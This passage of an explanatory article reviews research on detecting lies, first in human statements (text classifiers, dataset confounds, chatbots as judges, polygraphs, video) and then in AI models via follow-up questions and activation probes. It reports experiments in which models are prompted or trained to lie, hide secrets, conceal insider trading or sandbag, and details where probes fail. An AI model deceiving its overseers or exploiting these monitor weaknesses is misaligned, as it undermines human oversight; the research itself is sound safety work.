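The newest approach uses *embeddings*. A language model converts a whole passage into a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so "I stayed in my seat" would get a list close to that of the student's second sentence, even though the only words they share are *I* and *my*. But no single number has a readable meaning, so it is hard to explain why the classifier labeled a statement deceptive. Loconte and colleagues found that only classifiers built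 on word categories and similar features could be tied directly to theories of deception. They recommend such classifiers for courts and airports unless a more opaque method is much more accurate.

### Training and testing

Training means finding the weights that best connect these numbers to the labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the classifier calculates a score *s* and converts it into a probability:

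*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Each *x* is a feature of the statement, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. Suppose training produced a constant of −0.2 and weights of −4 for first-person pronouns and 6 for negations (these numbers are invented). The student's denial would score −0.2 − 4 × 0.27 + 6 × 0.27 = 0.34, which gives a 58% probability of a lie. Neural networks work on the same principle but have far more weights. *Fine-tuning* takes a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and adjusts its weights using labelled lies and truths.

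A classifier with hundreds of weights can fit chance patterns in its training data, so researchers test it on statements it has not seen. Kleinberg and his colleagues trained on 4,542 stories and set aside 505 for testing. Alternatively, in cross-validation, researchers divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Kleinberg's team cross-validated a fine-tuned version of FLAN-T5, a small language model from Google, on the training stories, and it averaged 79.9%.

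Both procedures take their test statements from the same collection as the training statements. If a study paid only the liars by the word, a classifier that had merely learned to detect padding would pass. A harder test uses statements collected by different researchers, from other people and preferably on another subject.

### The 74.4% average

Loconte and colleagues found 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers. They could pool results for 3,653 of these, from 161 reports and 97 data sets. The average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). This figure is calculated for equal numbers of lies and truths, so it is comparable with the 54% that unaided human judges achieve.

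Newer techniques have added little accuracy. Classifiers that used embeddings were only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than those that used word categories and similar features. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, were 3.5 points more accurate than older statistical methods when researchers trained them for the task. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for a verdict, were 1.2 points less accurate than the older methods.

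These comparisons come from a second analysis, which adjusts for several features of each study at once. Its predicted accuracies are mostly around 80% because they average over the mix of methods and data sets in the literature, including data sets with unequal numbers of lies and truths. These accuracies are informative only when compared with each other, so the 78.7% predicted for large language models does not mean they beat the 74.4% average.

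Individual studies have found larger gains. Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned language model beat a word-count model by 5 to 23 points, depending on the material. The meta-analysis bases its estimate for large language models on only 12 reports. Embeddings also appear in everything from simple classifiers to chatbots, so it is hard to separate the effect of the text representation from that of the model. On these results, the field has so far gained little from newer methods, but applying them carefully might still gain more.

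The source of the statements mattered more than the technique. Accuracy was 18.5 points higher for online experiments than for in-person ones. Online studies tend to have more training data, which may explain part of the gap. Researchers tested only 24% of the 6,136 classifiers on independent data, where accuracy was 4.7 points lower than in cross-validation.

Loconte and colleagues conclude that verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, mainly because quite different methods reach similar accuracy. Human coders using Criteria-Based Content Analysis or Reality Monitoring reach about 70%, and interviews designed to make lying mentally harder reach 71%. If words carry only limited information about honesty, every good method should stall at about the same accuracy, however sophisticated the software.

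The results vary so widely that "ceiling" may be too strong a word for their average. If the meta-analysis's estimates of variation between data sets and between reports are right, a new report on a new data set could plausibly have an accuracy anywhere from about 33% to 95%. Many classifiers have already exceeded 75%, but it is unclear whether they would do so again on statements from elsewhere. The agreement with manual methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers often evaluated those methods on the same statements they had used to tune them, which inflates accuracy. Loconte and colleagues also could not test whether classifiers with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

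The average is still useful as a warning. When a new system is reported to be 90% accurate, the most likely explanation is that it is detecting some difference other than deception between the truthful and deceptive statements in the data.

### Confounds in the most popular data

More than half of the reports reanalysed existing data. One collection of hotel reviews, which Myle Ott and colleagues began publishing in 2011, appears in 74 of the 289 reports. The genuine reviews came from travel sites such as TripAdvisor, and the fake ones came from people paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to praise or criticise hotels. Loconte and colleagues write in their supplement that they excluded research on fake reviews, but their counts include 120 reports on the subject.

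The two groups therefore differ in more than honesty. One group chose to write about a hotel they had stayed in, and the other was paid to write about a hotel they had probably never seen. A classifier that recognises the style of paid online workers will get most of the labels right. The difference in who wrote the reviews and why is a *confound*, meaning that it accompanies the difference under study and can produce the same result.

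Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, used smartphone reviews to measure how much such differences matter. They asked phone owners to write either an honest review or one that contradicted their real opinion, and asked other people to review phones they had never owned. They also collected Amazon reviews by verified buyers, matching them for phone and star rating as far as possible. By choosing which reviews to compare, they could add one confound at a time. They tested positive and negative reviews separately, so each accuracy in the table is a range.

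| What differed between honest and fake reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty and ownership of the phone | 66–74% |
| Honesty and the source of the review | 84–87% |
| Honesty, ownership and source | 88% |

Knowing where a review came from raised accuracy by at least 15 percentage points, even though the researchers had removed features such as site-specific phrases. The last row has the same structure as the hotel data. The exact figures for phone reviews may not apply to hotel reviews, but accuracies of around 90% on the hotel reviews are clearly poor evidence that software can recognise lies.

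The hotel data contain other hints of the same problem. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on three data sets. It reached 92% on the hotel reviews but only 58% on students' statements about people they liked or disliked. Of the ten labelled reviews most similar to a given fake one, about seven were also fake, compared with the five expected if similarity were unrelated to the label. Fake hotel reviews evidently resemble one another, but this could be because paid workers wrote them as easily as because the writers were lying.

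Ownership also matters because people who know a product can draw on real experience when they lie about it, as the student in the cheating game can. Soldner and his colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a classifier had limited success distinguishing honest reviews from reviews of products the writers didn't know. Its accuracy fell to about chance when the writers lied about products they did know.

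The second most popular data set consists of 121 video clips, with transcripts, of people speaking in connection with court trials. Its creators labelled most clips by the trial's outcome, marking a defendant's statements as deceptive after a guilty verdict and as truthful after an acquittal or exoneration. Juries make mistakes, and an acquittal may only mean that the prosecution had too little evidence, so a classifier trained on these labels is partly learning to predict verdicts rather than deception.

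The software may also be learning who the speakers are. Camara, Maul and colleagues (2022), in *Can lies be faked?*, examined the 110 clips that show the speaker clearly. Of the clips of men, 78.6% were labelled "truthful", compared with 35.3% of the clips of women. A program that labelled every man truthful and every woman deceptive would be right 70% of the time. One person appears in 21 of the 110 clips, so a program could also score better by recognising someone from its training data. Transcripts leave out faces but still contain names, relationships and case details that could identify a speaker.

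### New topics and languages

A classifier may fail on new material even if its training data have no such flaws. Loconte and colleagues review classifiers that detected false opinions but did no better than chance on false intentions. This is unsurprising if a classifier gives weight to particular words, since a mention of the bathroom might help it judge a hotel review but not a traveller's plans for next week. The average loss of 4.7 points on independent data hides such failures, partly because "independent" data may be more material of the same kind.

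Some linguistic cues to deception carried over from one topic to another only when the language stayed the same. English accounts for 82% of the reports, so there is little evidence for most languages. Nearly two-thirds of the reports cover only wholly invented accounts, although everyday liars more often add a false detail to a true story or leave something out.

Loconte and colleagues propose pooling the available data into one large multilingual collection and training a general model of deception on it. This would prevent a classifier from relying on the quirks of a single data set, but it would not correct wrong labels, and if paid fake reviews dominated the collection, the model would still learn mainly about those. Liars can also use software to evade detection. When Kleinberg and colleagues had a language model rewrite invented stories to get past a particular classifier, that classifier's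 accuracy fell to 51%.

### Language models as judges

A user can paste a statement into a chatbot and ask whether it is truthful. The chatbot needs no special training for this. It draws on what it learned about lying in its general training, which presumably included both the research literature and the popular belief that liars look away.

The first results came from a 2024 study in which Markowitz and the communication researcher Jeffrey Hancock tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, all now obsolete. According to Markowitz and Levine's summary, the models were about as accurate as human judges and classified almost every statement as true, even when the prompt encouraged suspicion. They remained substantially truth-biased after being told how many of the statements were lies.

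In 2025 Markowitz and Levine showed that the bias could also go the other way. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was truth-biased when it judged people talking about friends, but strongly biased towards lies when it judged video interviews from the cheating game. Asking it to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate did not meaningfully change its accuracy or bias. It may have treated the setting as a sign of guilt, since an interrogation about cheating sounds more suspicious than a chat about a friend.

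Miah and colleagues got better results by first showing the models labelled examples. With well-chosen examples, GPT-4o reached 80% on the trial transcripts and 75% on the hotel reviews, but only 56% on the statements about liked and disliked people. The two high scores come from the data sets with serious confounds. A language model might also know the outcome of a widely reported trial.

The models gave familiar reasons for their verdicts, such as how detailed a statement was. Llama 3.1 cited specific detail, or the lack of it, when judging 86 of the hotel reviews. It labelled all 67 reviews that it found vague as fake, but 13 of those were genuine. It accepted the other 19 because they were detailed, but 7 of those were fake. The rule worked reasonably well for these reviews but failed on informal speech. Llama faulted 16 statements about other people for vagueness and labelled them all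 "deceptive", but 11 were true. Asking the models to explain their verdicts did not consistently improve accuracy.

In August 2026, Markowitz and Levine tested whether better instructions would help the models, using seven theories of deception. Six appeared in the previous section. The seventh, information manipulation theory, holds that people deceive by secretly breaking the ordinary rules of conversation, most often by leaving out something relevant. The researchers asked leading proponents of each theory for its most important publications, or chose the publications themselves when they got no answer, and collected 50 works in all.

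They then used *retrieval-augmented generation*, a technique that lets a language model consult documents before it answers. A program divided the publications into 5,808 passages. For each statement and theory, it selected the six passages on that theory that best matched the statement's words and meaning, and added them to the prompt. In the comparison condition, the model judged the same statement without these passages. With 700 statements, seven theories, four language models and two conditions, the experiment produced 39,200 verdicts.

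Overall accuracy was 54.6%, and the retrieved passages made no significant difference (54.5% with them and 54.6% without). The prompts in both conditions included a summary of the theory's main principles, so the test shows that adding six passages to such a summary did not significantly improve accuracy, not that theory is useless to a language model.

The choice of theory strongly affected how often the models judged statements truthful. The table below averages over both conditions. Its last column gives the mean of truth accuracy and lie accuracy. A judge who cannot tell lies from truths would score 50% on this measure, regardless of how often they judge statements truthful.

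| Theory in the prompt | Accuracy | Judged true | Truth accuracy | Lie accuracy | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 59% | 47% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Truth-default theory | 58% | 88% | 89% | 13% | 51% |
| Verifiability approach | 55% | 32% | 39% | 78% | 59% |
| Leakage | 53% | 56% | 58% | 47% | 52% |
| Four-factor theory | 53% | 58% | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Information manipulation theory | 53% | 68% | 68% | 31% | 49% |
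| Interpersonal deception theory | 51% | 59% | 58% | 40% | 49% |

Models given text about truth-default theory classified 88% of the statements as truthful, and models given text about the verifiability approach classified 32% as truthful. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gives the model a rule for deciding uncertain cases but no more information about the statement. The last column supports their conclusion for most of the theories. The exceptions are the two theories that direct the model to particular kinds of detail, and even their advantage comes largely from the hotel reviews.

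Truth-default theory's second place is misleading. About 59% of the 700 statements were true, so a program that labeled every statement true would have scored 59%, slightly more than the best of the seven. Levine, who created the theory, took no part in building the system or calculating the results.

On one set of 67 transcripts from the cheating interviews, models using interpersonal deception theory were right only 42% to 43% of the time. This is surprising because the theory is about how the two sides respond to each other, and these transcripts included the interviewer's questions as well as the student's answers. Models using leakage theory or four-factor theory also scored below 50%, while those using truth-default theory or details and complications scored about 70%.

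Only five of these 67 interviews contained lies, so accuracy here depends almost entirely on trusting honest students. A program that believed every student would have been right 93% of the time. Using the leakage theory without extra passages, the models caught 90% of the lies but accepted only 32% of the truthful interviews. They were far too suspicious, but they did not have the signs of lying backwards. Nor can five lies show whether interaction helps a detector. (The models using interpersonal deception theory did worse still, at around 30%, on other cheating interviews without the interviewer's side.)

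The four models were GPT-4o, Llama 3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude was the most accurate and the most likely to classify statements as truthful. More capable models existed by the time the study appeared, and they might do better. But they could still only use the information in the text, and short statements that can't be checked against known facts may not contain much.

### Polygraphs, faces and video

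Examiners use other machines to look for signs of lying in the body. In the most common polygraph test, the examiner compares the suspect's reactions to questions about the crime with those to other uncomfortable questions, such as whether they have ever stolen anything. A stronger reaction to the questions about the crime counts as a sign of guilt. But the machine measures arousal, and an innocent person may also react most strongly to the question that could send them to prison.

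The National Research Council's independent review found a median accuracy index of 0.86, which suggests that polygraphs pick up some real information in controlled tests, but the council expected lower accuracy in the field. Camara and colleagues consider the polygraph unreliable and note that current advice is against using it in official settings.

Video systems analyse facial movements, gestures and sometimes the voice. Their published results look far better than the polygraph's. Camara and colleagues list studies that used only the picture to classify the trial clips, with accuracies from 57% to 100% and several above 90%. Three human annotators averaged 47% on the same kind of material without sound or transcript, and 56% with both.

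These systems use the same clips in which the speaker's sex alone is enough to classify statements as true or false with 70% accuracy. Mambreyan and colleagues, who first pointed out this imbalance between the sexes, obtained 57% accuracy from a classifier that used movement patterns, and 65% when they added a program that recognises the speaker's sex. Another team had earlier reported an AUROC of about 0.90 for the same type of movement features. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the earlier system had benefited from something other than signs of lying.

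A neural network that Miah and colleagues trained on video reached 82% on the trial clips, but only 54% on the recordings of speakers describing people they liked or disliked. The researchers think the witnesses in court gave themselves away with small, unrehearsed movements, whereas the other speakers were following instructions and could control their expressions.

The design of the second data set suggests a simpler explanation. It has 80 speakers, equally divided between men and women and between Black and white people, and each speaker tells two lies and two truths. Recognising a speaker's face, sex or race therefore gives no clue to the answer. The network lost nearly all of its advantage when these shortcuts were unavailable. Low stakes may also have contributed, and an experiment with balanced recordings of serious lies could separate the two explanations.

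General-purpose models that accept video did even worse. Without special training, two of them scored between 50% and 52% on both sets of recordings. One described a witness as making minimal hand gestures when she was moving her hands a lot. Such models often examine only a few frames per second, too few to catch the fleeting expressions in Ekman's theory. In 2020, Belavadi and colleagues evaluated systems that combine several kinds of signal and found insufficient evidence that they would be accurate enough for use outside the laboratory.

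### When people overrule the software

Agencies that buy lie-detection software will usually leave the final decision to a person, which can make the results less accurate. Loconte and colleagues cite two experiments in which human involvement tended to lower the accuracy of software that performed well without it. Kleinberg and Verschuere published one in 2021, and Loconte's group published the other, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, in 2026.

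A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the software is right about 74% of statements, a person is right about 54%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 48% of the statements, and the software will be right in 71% of those disagreements. Accuracy falls to 54% if the person overrules the software every time they disagree, and to 64% if they overrule it in a random half of the disagreements. To improve on the software, the person would have to know which of its verdicts to distrust.

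People also sometimes rely too much on such software's advice about lies. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues as evidence. This overreliance is most dangerous when lies are rare or the software is used in conditions its developers didn't test. At the imaginary checkpoint described earlier, an officer who accused everyone the detector flagged would be wrong about 97% of them.

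The calculation in favour of the software assumes that the program and the interviewer judge from the same words, but an interviewer often has other information. If the program classifies a student's denial of cheating as truthful, but her partner has admitted that they both copied the answers, the interviewer has a good reason to overrule the program.

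## Reading deception from an AI model's answers and internal activations

Unlike someone interviewing a person, an investigator who suspects a language model of lying can ask it the same question a thousand times, or go back to the moment just after a suspicious answer and try a different follow-up. If she has a copy of the model, she can also record the numbers it computes while producing the answer, called *activations*. Several groups have built lie detectors that use these techniques.

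These detectors are cue-based because they look for a signature of dishonesty that should recur across situations. Someone might train a detector on simple statements about animals, then use it on a model that is hiding an illegal share trade, without giving the detector any information about the trade. The reasoning resembles cue theories of human lying, in which lying changes the speaker's state in a way that leaves a trace.

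Activations are cues only by analogy, however. They are steps in the calculation that produces the behaviour, so their nearest human equivalent is brain activity rather than a pause or a blush. A difference that matters more in practice is that activations recorded during an answer contain traces of the context, because a language model calculates each word from everything earlier in the conversation, including its instructions. A detector may therefore appear to have found a sign of lying when it has only picked up an instruction to lie.

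Most of the studies below count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to mislead. Researchers often test for belief only by checking that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie.

### Asking unrelated questions

In 2023, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues published a lie-detection method that needs no access to activations. After a suspected lie, the investigator asks the model a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions. The investigator then uses a classifier to detect a pattern across all the answers, so no single answer has to reveal the lie. The method works only if a model that has just lied answers unrelated questions slightly differently from one that has just been honest.

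Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt this detector at the UK's AI Security Institute with the original 50 questions. For each question, they took the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability of answering "yes" to its probability of answering "no". If the model would say "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, the result is ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4. With the percentages reversed, it would be −1.4. Logistic regression, the method described earlier for written statements, then uses known lies and honest answers to set the weight of each of the 50 numbers.

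The original detector had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal, and it showed some promise on kinds of lies missing from its training data. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues did not find a good way to set a threshold. The model must also answer the 50 questions without reasoning first, so Cooney and colleagues could not train the detector for models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose reasoning they could not turn off.

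They also tried replacing the 50 probabilities with activations recorded at the same 50 answers. The median *balanced accuracy* (the mean of lie accuracy and truth accuracy) fell from 0.81 to 0.76, so access to a model's internals evidently doesn't guarantee a better detector.

### How a linear probe works

Most detectors that use activations are linear probes. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. This list is usually written *h*. Building a probe takes five steps:

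1. Choose a layer. Gemma 2 27B, a model from Google, has 46 of them. Researchers usually compare several on spare data or pick one near the middle.
2. Collect activations on honest and dishonest answers. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose 2025 probe is the usual point of comparison, fed the model the same factual statements under two instructions. One told it to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one.
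3. Learn the weights. Logistic regression finds a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, and a constant *b* that best separate the two groups.
4. Score new answers. The score of a token is *w*·*h* + *b*, the same weighted sum that a text classifier uses, with activations in place of word counts. The score of an answer is usually the average over its tokens.
5. Set a threshold. The investigator runs the probe on ordinary answers that she assumes are honest and picks the score that only, say, 1% of them exceed.

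Suppose *h* had only three numbers, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and training had produced the weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.5. The score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. If the investigator set the threshold at 0.9 because only 1% of ordinary answers scored above it, they would not flag this answer.

In the second step, Goldowsky-Dill and his colleagues left out the last five tokens of every statement. For a statement about the blue whale, the probe might get the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false. This keeps the probe from learning to recognise false sentences, so it has to use whatever the two instructions changed inside the model, which the researchers hoped was an intention to deceive.

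### Promising early results

The probe did surprisingly well on material very different from its training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests for behaviors such as concealing insider trading and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly in an evaluation). In its best-known result, it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

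That second figure was too high. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could match the figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores a whole answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across ordinary answers. With the threshold set on whole answers, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. This drop means the corrected threshold is higher, so the original one had been flagging more than 1% of ordinary answers. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

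Even with the corrected figures, the probe would be a strong detector if it performed as well elsewhere. But as at the checkpoint, most flags would be false alarms if lies were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 7% of the probe's flags would be correct.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six small models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Probes on the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), did no better than chance. Probes on ordinary models with 7 billion or more parameters reached 70% to 80% accuracy, and those on a reasoning model of similar size exceeded 90%. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and then fell slightly.

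The researchers also tested whether the signal lay along a single direction in the activations. They trained a probe, removed the direction it had found, and trained a new probe on what was left. In Qwen 3B they could do this about 20 times before accuracy fell to chance, and in two larger models nearly 100 times. If deception had a single signature, the first removal should have caused most of the drop in accuracy. The many directions may not be different forms of deception, because a probe could also use any other difference between the two sets of arguments. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an argument for a wrong answer may not produce true deception.

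### Liars' Bench

Each early study used a few kinds of lie, so it was hard to know whether a probe would work on others. In 2025, Kieron Kretschmar, Walter Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive answers produced by open-weight models (models anyone can download) in six scenarios. The scenarios vary in why the model lies and what it lies about. Both the unrelated-questions detector and the Goldowsky-Dill probe had balanced accuracies close to chance in many of the scenarios.

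One possible explanation was that the probes were too simple or used the wrong layer. Moustafa, Feser and Mai tested this in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026) on four of the benchmark's sets. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a large collection of paired truthful and dishonest chatbot responses, and applied them to Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe at two depths. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on one half of each set and tested on the other, using activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

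| Test set | What the model lies about | One-fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | A property of its own, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The answer to a question about dangerous biology or hacking | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
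| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

Using the deeper layer improved results on the first two sets but worsened them on the third. A probe that could combine pairs of activations did no better overall than the linear one. On Gemma 2 27B, Moustafa and colleagues found that probes scored about the same with or without a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites activations as a much longer list, mostly zeros, in which each number is supposed to stand for one concept.

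The near-perfect scores in the right-hand column are weak evidence of a readable sign of lying. A probe trained and tested on one collection can use any difference between the honest and deceptive answers in that collection, just as a text classifier can score 90% on hotel reviews by recognising paid writers.

The AUROC of 0.13 in the last row means that the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Liars' Bench reports a similar 0.12 with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Reversing the probe's scores would turn 0.13 into 0.87, but it would also turn 0.84 on the Convincing Game into 0.16. An investigator would therefore need to know which kind of lie to expect before choosing whether to reverse the scores.

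Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. Another explanation is that the probe learned to detect disobedience rather than dishonesty. Safety training teaches models not to help with weapons, so a model that falsely denies knowing how to make one is doing roughly what its developers taught it. A probe that detects disobedience would therefore classify that denial as honest.

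The scores on the third set are less certain because many of its labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety restrictions to check the set's Llama answers, and this model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the official answer is wrong, a model that contradicts it may be right rather than lying.

More varied training data did not solve the problem either. DolusChat contains invented claims, omissions and exaggerations, and the best type to train on depended on the test set and the layer. Training on all three together was never best. Moustafa and colleagues tested only two layer depths and did not check for statistical significance, so the exact rankings may not replicate. The drops in performance from one kind of lie to another are more convincing because they are large.

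### Lies on instruction and lies from training

In nearly all these experiments, a prompt leads the model to lie. A developer would be more worried about a model that had learned during training to hide something. Cooney and colleagues compared the two cases using the unrelated-questions detector, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a new probe of their own.

After a suspicious answer, the investigator asks the model whether it lied, and the new probe uses the activations as the model answers yes or no. This reply may also be a lie, so the training examples include models that lie and then either confess or deny it.

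To study lies told on instruction, the researchers collected about 5,000 answers to trivia questions from each of 31 models, which ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. All the detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is good news, because earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had suggested that probes might fail on stronger models.

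The team then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. Some assumed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied having any idea of the user's gender. Others deliberately got mathematics questions wrong when asked in English. The table shows median results.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
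|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked answers fairly well (0.75), but its classifications were barely better than chance (0.52). This suggests that the threshold, which the researchers had set using everyday requests, was wrong for these conversations. An investigator facing a new kind of lie would have no labelled examples to use for adjusting it.

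Training did not always cause the drop. When the researchers used a prompt, instead of training, to make a model keep the user's gender secret, the first two detectors still performed at chance, so they evidently fail on this kind of secret whether the model is trained or prompted to keep it. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably did cause its decline.

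A language model that read the suspect's written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the secret.

### A separate probe for each kind of lie

If no single direction in the activations corresponds to deception, it might be better to train a probe for each kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues first tested which choices matter most when building a probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts in the training statements, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and each of the other three choices accounted for no more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions accounted for 71%.

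They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion, concealment, partial truth and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten data sets. The original Goldowsky-Dill instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate data, raised it to 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 specialised probes for each data set raised it to 0.797.

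The gains varied widely. On the Convincing Game, the original probe already had an AUROC of 0.984, which left almost no room for improvement. On sandbagging, a probe for concealment raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657. The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they have stated elsewhere. A probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC on those questions from 0.374 to 0.697, which is still modest.

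The mean of 0.797 is too optimistic as a forecast, because the researchers chose the best probes after seeing the results, and the highest of 16 scores is partly due to luck. To check how much of the gain was real, they picked the best probe on half of each data set and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are not just noise.

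A harder test is whether the probe for a given kind of deception works best on that kind. The researchers generated a new data set for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the original probe on 12 of these data sets but ranked in the top three on only 8. Random rankings would put it in the top three on about 3. Many of the probes also gave very similar scores, so the 16 named kinds probably reflect fewer real differences.

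Natarajan and colleagues think instructions matter so much because probes detect intentions rather than subject matter. Their results could also mean that the probe detects only the effect of being told to behave in a certain way. The training statements are identical under the two instructions, so the probe learns only from the contrast between the instructions, and changing that contrast would alter the probe a great deal in either case.

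One of their examples points to the second reading. A prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe reacted to a truthful answer that didn't fit the role. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies correctly left the answer unflagged.

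They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe built for it. This is sensible, but someone must first work out what the model might hide and why. A universal sign of lying was supposed to make this information about context unnecessary. Combining the different instructions in one probe does not remove the need to choose. When Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on the more varied data from this work, its median balanced accuracy across their models was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe.

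### Role-play and confounds

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) examined what probes respond to, beginning with role-play. A language model playing a flat-earther will deny facts that it normally states correctly. The researchers wanted to know whether a probe would flag such a denial as false or accept it because it fits the character.

Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. The 15 characters had beliefs that conflict with the facts, and included a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. One of the researchers checked all 8,916 answers by hand.

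They tested eight earlier probes and an adapted version of one of them. Most separated the true answers from the false ones well on Llama, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the instruction to play a character accompanied all of the false answers and none of the true ones, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, without any information about truth.

The researchers removed this shortcut by placing both answers after the same role-play instruction. In one pair, a model told to be a staunch conspiracy theorist appears to say in one answer that the 1969 Moon landing was real and in the other that the government faked it. The AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

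Half of these answers now appeared in a setting where the model had not produced them, which could have confused the probes. To rule this out, the researchers also placed both answers after the ordinary assistant instruction. Average performance was then slightly better than in the original test, and the "did you lie?" probe reached 0.991, so the role-play instruction itself had caused the drop. With the "did you lie?" probe, the model may have answered the follow-up question in character, since a flat-earther who has just called the Earth round has said something he believes is false.

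To find out what the probes were following, the team built three more tests, each of which sets truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: true answers are usually the ones a model is most likely to give. In this test, the model first sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer far more likely than a right one.
- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The instructions leave it free to agree or disagree with her.
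- Compliance: the true answer breaks an instruction, and the false answer follows it.

In the compliance test, for example, the instructions require a single number in square brackets, and the question is what 7 + 6 equals. The true answer is "(13)", which has the wrong brackets, and the false answer is "[11]", which has the right ones. A probe that tracks truth should give "[11]" the higher deception score. A probe that tracks compliance will give "(13)" the higher score because it breaks the rule. If it does this for every pair, its AUROC is 0.

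A probe meant to detect honesty could easily learn to detect obedience instead. Developers train chatbots to be honest and to follow instructions, so in ordinary material a dishonest answer usually disobeys instructions too. Training on such material gives the probe no basis for tracking one rather than the other. The table gives AUROCs on Llama for some of the probes.

| Probe, by training data | Role-play, original answers | Role-play, same instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
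|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
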